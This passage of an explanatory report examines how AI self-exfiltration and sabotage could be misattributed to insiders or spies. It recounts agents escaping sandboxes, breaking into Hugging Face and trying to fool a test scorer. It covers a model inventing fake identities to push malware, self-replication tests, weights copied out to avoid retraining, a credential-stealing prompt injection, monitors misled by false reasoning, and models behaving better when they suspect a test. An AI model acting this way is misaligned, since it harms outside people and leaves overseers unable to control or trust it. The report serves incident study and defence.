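# AI self-exfiltration or sabotage mistaken for insider theft or foreign espionage

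## The scenario and the terms it needs

AI companies now let AI models work on their internal systems with much the same access as their staff. A model could use that access, without anyone intending it, to copy its own file out of the company or to damage the company's code and research. The evidence may seem to point to an employee stealing from the company or a foreign intelligence service, because the model often works through an employee's account and security teams have learned to look for people. *Attribution* means working out who or what carried out an act, on whose behalf, and with what confidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude models have already gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

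### Model weights and their value

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called the *model weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone with a copy, suitable chips and the right software can run the model and use it to answer questions and write code.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) attributes the value of a model's weights to the computing power, data and engineering that go into training them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids nearly all of that expense and work, but needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may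 reveal. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two.

Prices have changed since then, and the incentive to steal a model's weights has probably grown. A security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), relays an explanation from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that theft becomes the more attractive route as developers check their customers more strictly and make it harder to train imitations on a model's answers.

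The weights of a leading model are a single digital object so large that taking them over a network means moving terabytes, which helps an investigator. Research know-how, by contrast, sits in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

### Who and what can reach them

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic lists some of the barriers to an employee stealing the weights. A second employee must approve access, and limits on outgoing network traffic make a multi-terabyte transfer slow and easier to notice. These protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. They are not meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than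 skill, so the term covers any insider, including an ordinary engineer, who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time.

Contractors usually have less access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They could query the model but could not copy its weights, and nobody took any.

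A *service account* is an account that belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job, so activity at an odd hour doesn't necessarily mean that someone was at a keyboard.

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. An *agent run* is one execution of an agent on one task, with a start, an end and a record. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine and can reach the user's files, command line and network.

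An agent of this kind may sign in as the person it works for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems then often log the agent's requests exactly as they would log the person's own. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) goes further and holds that when an agent uses a person's credential, no one can tell the two apart from any downstream log. This is true of logs that record only the credential. The agent's operator may also have *run records*, which contain the prompts, reasoning, tool calls, times and credentials of each run.

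Sometimes no monitoring records exist. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes a case in which an employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned of the unmonitored agents only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without monitoring records.

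### The AI as an insider

A *misaligned* model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. *Self-exfiltration* is when an AI copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. *Sabotage* is deliberate damage to code, research, data or systems by someone or something trusted with access. Anthropic's February report gives the example of a model that tampers with a few well-chosen experiments so that researchers reach the opposite conclusion. If the sub-agent that deleted the jobs really made a mistake, the deletion was not sabotage.

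Security specialists have long used the word *insider* for a trusted person who does harm from within. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer proposed extending the word to machines in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary published on 8 January 2025 by RUSI, the British defence and security think tank. They defined an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and noted that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They had few real cases to cite and mentioned only one, a robot that had "kidnapped" twelve other robots. They complained that people who guard organisations against insiders were mostly not thinking about AI, while AI experts were mostly not thinking about insiders. Their later paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), traces the scenario to Martin's 2024 book, *Insider Risk and Personnel Security*.

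*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, urges the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as possible insiders, although most existing insider rules refer to "a person". The official definitions it cites count harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so officials can plan for the risk without settling whether a model has intentions. The memorandum also calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. This claim concerns the harm an insider can do, and does not imply that a model and a person leave the same evidence.

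Martin and Mercer expected AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, since an AI can take in more information and is better at spotting patterns in it. Anthropic's February report gives a reason to doubt this, at least for Claude Opus 4.6. The company argued that self-exfiltration is so complicated that the model would very likely have to spell out its plan in the reasoning text it writes as it works, a record no human thief leaves, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. But this argument depends on the limits of one model, and on somebody keeping and reading the reasoning text. By August Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", chiefly because of a test in which models attacked real targets on the internet, though it conceded that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

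### Evidence that models can copy themselves

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could copy a model to another server when told to. The agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy the model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy there. A run counted as a success when the copy answered requests.

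| Model acting as agent | Weights it copied | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they copied themselves in full. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 run on their makers' servers, where the agent could not reach their weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to copy instead. The 81% therefore measures skill at the task, not self-exfiltration. That skill had grown fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs.

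In a further trial, the researchers gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, the model copied itself to a machine in the United States. The US copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy copied itself to one in India. The three transfers took 2 hours 41 minutes.

These results fall well short of a theft from an AI company. Each server had one easy flaw and none of a working system's defences. The prompt named the target, and the researchers had made sure the machines had chips able to run the model. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, a small fraction of the terabytes a leading model takes up, and the transfer faced no traffic limits and needed no second approver.

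Most importantly, the agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues measured what models can do, which they distinguish from what models are inclined to do. They cite a 2024 experiment on inclination by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations as of December 2025. Given the public evidence, an investigator can reasonably check for self-exfiltration but has little reason to presume it.

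### Misreading, posing and framing

*Misreading* means that investigators blame the wrong party even though no one tried to deceive them. For example, a company misreads accurate logs if it disciplines an employee for a deletion that an AI agent made under the employee's name.

*Posing* means that an AI presents itself as a human to get something done. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent proposed a change to an open-source software project, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change.

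*Framing* means planting evidence so that a particular person, group or state takes the blame. For example, a model could sabotage an experiment and leave signs pointing to a named colleague. Intelligence services have an older term, *false flag*, for an operation made to look like another party's work.

How far an investigator can trust the evidence depends on which of these has happened. After a misreading, the records are accurate but incomplete, and investigators can correct the mistake with the missing ones, above all the run records. Posing puts a false identity into the record, but that identity is often invented, so a search for the person behind it finds no one. Framing would be harder to undo because the trail leads to a real person, who may well have had the access and a grievance. Posing can also cause a misreading as a side effect. For example, an account that an AI opened only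 to finish a task may lead investigators to look for a human hacker.

### The example case

Suppose a monitor at an AI company reports that 1 terabyte of encrypted data began leaving a storage cluster at 02:10 for a rented server abroad. The transfer runs under an access token, a digital pass that a system accepts in place of a password. The token belongs to an engineer who has just resigned, and a coding agent also works under it.

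A terabyte is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit, a billion bits, per second, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2 hours 13 minutes, so it ends at around 04:23. At a tenth of that speed it would last more than 22 hours, well into the working day, which is why companies limit outgoing traffic from sensitive systems. The volume does not reveal the contents. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests needs roughly one gigabyte per billion weights, and at that ratio a terabyte would hold a model of about a trillion weights. It could equally be part of a larger model, or a set of training data, and the encryption hides which. There may even be an innocent explanation, since large transfers of models are routine in this line of work.

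If the transfer was a theft, there are three suspects. The engineer had access, and the resignation suggests a motive. A foreign intelligence service could have stolen the token or recruited its owner. The model behind the coding agent could have used the token to copy its own weights out. Anthropic's engineers sort agent risks in much the same way, into misuse by the user, attack from outside and misbehaviour by the model.

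More than one suspect can also be involved in the same incident. In February 2026, in an authorised exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. An outsider wrote the instruction, an employee started the run, and the model sent the credentials. In the example case, proof that the coding agent had started the transfer at 02:10 would not show whether the engineer, a foreign service or nobody had told it to.

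## Two AI incidents first investigated as ordinary security breaches

At least twice, security staff have investigated an AI agent's actions as a conventional breach before they learned the cause. The first case occurred at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, where a team was training an agent called ROME. The second began inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and spread to Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

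### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

ROME is an open-source agent that writes and runs code. Its developers trained it partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts a task over many steps, software scores the outcome, and a training program adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, or *episode*, took place in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that limits the network access of programs inside it.

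*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that early one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers that violated its rules. Some of the traffic was probing machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. ROME's developers knew which servers the traffic came from, but not which program had produced it. They assumed that someone had misconfigured the rules for outgoing traffic or that an outsider had broken in.

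Both guesses were reasonable. Criminals often use hacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency because the victim pays for the chips and electricity, and a misconfigured rule would explain how forbidden traffic got out. But the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training system's records. The forbidden traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The timing alone did not prove that the agent had initiated the traffic, since malicious software hidden in a package it had installed would also have run during those episodes. However, the model's logs for the same episodes showed the agent itself issuing the commands that led to the traffic.

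In the most striking instance, the agent opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to an address outside the company. Because this kind of connection starts inside the network, a firewall that blocks incoming connections lets it through, and whoever is at the other end can then send commands back in. An investigator who found the tunnel but had no agent logs could reasonably suspect an intruder, or an employee preparing a way back in. The agent also diverted chips meant for training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. The developers call both side effects of reinforcement learning but do not explain what score the mining could have improved.

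Their short account omits the date of the first alert, the number of alerts, how long the team pursued the wrong explanations, and who owned the outside address. The address's ownership matters most here because, if it belonged to a real person, somebody might have planted instructions in material that the agent read while it worked. The developers rule out such instructions only in the task prompts.

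### OpenAI's early warnings

Much more is public about the second case. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026, with a table of events timed to the minute. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, drawing on the agents' run records.

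The incident arose from OpenAI's tests of two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a *flag*, secret data that proves it got in. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI's customers also use. The other was an internal research model that was trained for persistence and that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

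The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They requested software packages from Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's servers that fetches packages from outside and stores copies. Many agents shared the same Artifactory login. In May agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory's files, and by 26 May they had found a way to make Artifactory fetch outside web pages for them. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

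The following day, 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network entry points to find out which are open. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One likely factor is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the port sweep may have looked normal.

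Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. On 5 July the responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, along with added scripts that could run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the shared login. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

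OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts before the break-in. Staff let the evaluation continue after the first. They treated the second as a security incident but concentrated on securing Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. The rebuild erased the messages and closed the known hole, but did not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time by writing messages as folder names.

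### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents working on separate tasks inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. The main steps that followed, with OpenAI's times, were these:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in another organisation's test application on the cloud service Modal, which becomes their base outside OpenAI |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Using leaked login details, agents start storing files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" |
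| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shares them on the message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A specially crafted dataset causes a Hugging Face server to return its own secret credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face arrives in OpenAI's test environment |
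| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |

Within 13 hours of running that first command, the agents had administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's clusters. Activity then dropped at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The defenders did not cause this, and METR could not establish why it happened. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

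Every part of the route belonged to someone else: the 14 tokens to Hugging Face users, the outside base to a Modal customer, and the file store to a user of Organization 1. An investigator who traced the log entries to the registered account holders would have found people who had, at worst, been careless with a password or left an application open.

### Two companies investigate the same intrusion

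Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from beginning to end. The company correctly inferred this from many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model was involved or whose it was, and considered both a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and an open-weight model without safeguards.

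Either possibility implied that a person or group had chosen to attack, and Hugging Face referred to whoever was using the agents as "the attacker". It had also noticed that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research, which was a clue to their real origin but was equally consistent with a criminal who had borrowed the software. Neither possibility was correct. A developer had switched off its own model's safeguards for a test, and no human had selected Hugging Face as a target. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

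Hugging Face had good evidence. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) quotes from the fuller timeline that the company published later in July. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, running from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes preparations at the outside base. While expelling the intruder, Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base, and it matched them against its platform logs. The agents had encrypted many of their files, and Hugging Face decoded most of these with an open-weight model after finding that commercial models refused such work.

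OpenAI, meanwhile, responded to the disclosure as a customer and possible victim. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Five days earlier, a file from the break-in had arrived in OpenAI's own test environment.

The alert that eventually led to the answer came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the identities and permissions attached to Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems that day. Some of them ran on a third model, also internal, and had regained administrator rights using keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. OpenAI says its agents' attacks on its own systems played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Responders connected the alert with ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half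 hours after the alert, but they did not yet see anything connecting it with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. While examining how agents had taken a signing key out of Artifactory, OpenAI's security staff found that the agents had used a single account at Organization 1 as a *staging account*, to store tools and stolen data. Files saved from that account included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. It added that its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the *hostname*, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

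In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a blog post based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies the call about the credentials as the moment of discovery. OpenAI is more careful in its later technical report, writing that the matching credentials raised the possibility of a common cause, which the hostname and the account then supported.

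That caution is justified because leaked credentials can circulate widely, so two companies may find the same ones and still be dealing with different intruders. A shared staging account reduces the number of possible intruders, but this account's login details had also leaked. The hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, but it would also have appeared if an outsider had broken into Artifactory and relayed traffic through it. An investigator would need the run records to rule that out, and OpenAI had them but Hugging Face did not. Hugging Face had the evidence of what the intruder had done on its servers, and nobody had compared the two sets of evidence until 20 July.

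The two companies made different mistakes. Hugging Face knew that an AI was responsible for the break-in but wrongly assumed that somebody had sent it to attack. OpenAI knew that its agents were attacking internal systems, and some staff had noticed misconduct as early as May, but it did not realise that the agents had also broken into another company. The first alert that OpenAI staff had correctly traced to ExploitGym came 23 days before the match.

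In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged responsibility and wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate for the activity inside OpenAI, but the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn about the rest. Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal response comes from OpenAI. METR did not examine that response or check the claims in the company's report.

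Hugging Face's view of the incident changed as soon as it knew who was involved. On 21 July its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article added that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier expects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face had not accused any state, but from 16 to 20 July it was describing an attack by an unknown party with an unknown model, and anyone inclined to suspect a foreign government had little evidence to the contrary.

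### How many agents took part, and why

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and a copy of the main message board. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of separate runs that shared tools and credentials had looked like a single intruder to Hugging Face, which still wrote of "the agent" in the timeline that Schneier quotes.

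The agents looked for ways to cheat because some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. In these tasks, the weakness that the agent must use cannot give it access to the flag. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the formula that generates the flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything.

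The agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags they had calculated. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this scorer. They searched Hugging Face for earlier test runs or parts of the scoring software that might show how it worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a scorer. If that is correct, the agents could have received full marks without the break-in by submitting their calculated flags on the first day.

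Both companies initially concluded that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test solutions. OpenAI wrote this in July, and Hugging Face inferred it from its logs. METR, however, thinks learning how the scorer worked was the more important goal. It analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. Most agents wanted both, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

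METR acknowledges a weakness in the classification. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught the model making errors. It did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable, because METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the runs that had sent them.

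The agents wanted to know how a test would be scored, but nothing they stole would have suggested this to an investigator without the transcripts. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, private network and staff messaging system, and they copied private source code. A spy might want all of that, and so might a criminal planning extortion or an attack on Hugging Face's customers.

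### Misreading without deception

None of these errors required an AI to mislead the investigators. The ROME developers do not report that their agent tried to hide the tunnel or the mining. The firewall recorded which servers had sent the traffic but could not record that an agent was behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the evidence and interpreted it as a familiar type of incident.

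The OpenAI agents were not candid, however. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and some falsified records of their own commands while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. Signs that they wanted to deceive people were rare and weak. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a title that made it look like routine diagnostics. Another chose the stolen token whose account looked most established, to improve its chances of getting access to a dataset. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

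Those acts could have misled an investigator, and one agent put a real user's name on its request by choosing a better-established account, but it did so to get the request approved. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an agent trying to make a person, a company or a state take the blame. METR searched for evasion and deception in general, and it cautions that its searches could have missed a few serious examples.

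False attributions can easily arise by accident. On 13 July an agent posted on the message board under another agent's name because it had confused the two, and the message set off an action that nobody had wanted. Agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of the day.

The agents had no plan to incriminate anyone, but that does not make their conduct innocent. Agents noted in their reasoning that the user had authorised them to attack only the target server, and most carried on regardless. The excerpts from this reasoning that METR published in late August, some of them in paraphrase, contradict Fortune's (2026) report a month earlier that the models may not even have thought of what they were doing as cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging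 Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

In both cases, investigators first considered human causes, including a misconfigured rule, an outside intruder, and an attacker using an unrestricted model. They did not accuse a named employee or a foreign government, and neither Alibaba's team nor OpenAI reported that a model had copied out its own weights. The incidents are good evidence that competent security teams can overlook or misunderstand an AI's responsibility even when nobody is deceiving them. It is an inference that such a mistake would lead investigators to accuse an innocent employee or a foreign state, and this would depend on how they treat the suspects they already expect.

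## What AI systems have done to disguise themselves or deflect blame

OpenAI's agents mostly tried to get past software. In late July 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face shut them out, an agent in a British government test tried to deceive people by inventing several identities, two of which it used to argue with a student who had caught it hiding malware in a software project.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

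The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven AI models could hack by having them attack two versions of a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for hacking exercises. It did 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. AISI deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. The other nine runs were among 43 that AISI gave Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents.

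That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that it began when Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional network. By coincidence, the agent found a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. It wrongly concluded that a computer inside the range would automatically install the project's next release, and that it could therefore get into the range by putting malware in that release. Tampering with software that the victim will later install is called a *supply-chain attack*.

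The project was a network scanner called myNetwork. Its maintainer, who decides which changes go into the code, had no connection to AISI. The agent used an account named miraholt31 to submit a pull request, or proposed change, that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) interviewed him and checked what he said against archived messages and emails. The agent, posting as miraholt31, replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second account for "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced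 by Willison (2026). Afterwards it used the miraholt31 account to thank the other account for its "independent verification".

The agent also edited earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code changes and explained the malware as a leftover from private testing. It considered starting again under a new identity. Still using invented names, it sent developers five file transfers, two of which contained malware, and left a fake automated message telling other AI agents that somebody had approved the change. The maintainer eventually rejected the change for security reasons.

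AISI discovered all this separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that the traffic stood out because the agents had ordinary internet access and no obvious need for Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later reviewed all 122 runs, a total of 212,840 messages. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, so an agent that stayed on the ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

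Another Mythos 5 run left a GitHub password token on a public page. Agents in separate runs found it and took over the account, so the activity under one username came from several runs. When GitHub suspended the account, an agent appealed, posing as a human.

### Whom the agent impersonated and whom people suspected

The evidence suggests the agent did not impersonate a real person. The parts of AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces describe "fabricated personas" and a second account "masquerading as another human user". GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos 5 made sock puppet accounts to socially engineer developers* reported that the model had impersonated real developers, which does not fit AISI's description. A search for Lena Brandt could still turn up an unconnected person with the same name.

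Demir thought he had caught a human hacker. He told Reuters that he had assumed this because the other party "was clearly lying to me", and he had not expected an AI to lie to real developers. The replies from the two accounts made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to examine it. This confirmed his suspicion about the malware but did not show who had written it. He learned that the other party was an AI only when AISI contacted him.

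It is not publicly known whom the maintainer suspected. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, whose GitHub comments discussed the malware but not its source. The evidence for a mistaken attribution therefore comes from one witness, who suspected a human hacker but no particular person or country. A more determined investigator might have suspected a state from the method alone, because Russian spies used a supply-chain attack to enter US government networks in the SolarWinds case of 2020, according to Reuters.

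### Whether the agent knew its target was real

During the run, the agent called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its lies would resemble bluffing in a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, tested that explanation by replaying the incident.

An agent on a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier text with a *compaction summary*. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some trials, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns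 while another program simulated the internet. In others, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, however, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 trials. The explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped the attack, unlike evidence that a person would be harmed. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily finish the attack in each of these trials.

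Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model concluded what would let it carry on rather than what the evidence supported. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited this file in 90% of its answers as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the underlying motive was to complete the task, but they had no detailed information about the model's training and regard their evidence for the cause as indirect.

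This makes it harder to use an agent's reasoning as evidence. A record in which the model repeatedly calls its target simulated looks like proof of an honest mistake, and a monitor may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident in another test because the model's false reasoning made the attack seem justified. Anthropic was more confident about the AISI case, saying its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

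The AISI researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models would attack an outsider. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts to reach its proper target.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malware to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
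| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

False identities were more common than malware for at least one model, Opus 4.8, which created them in 27% of its runs. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs, so its figures for both false identities and malware may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

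Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Its tests before release had given little warning, since Anthropic had found Mythos 5's general behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

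Later Claude models did much better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models had improved or had merely recognised that someone was testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's data cannot settle the question, because the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

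### A shortcut or a new kind of deception

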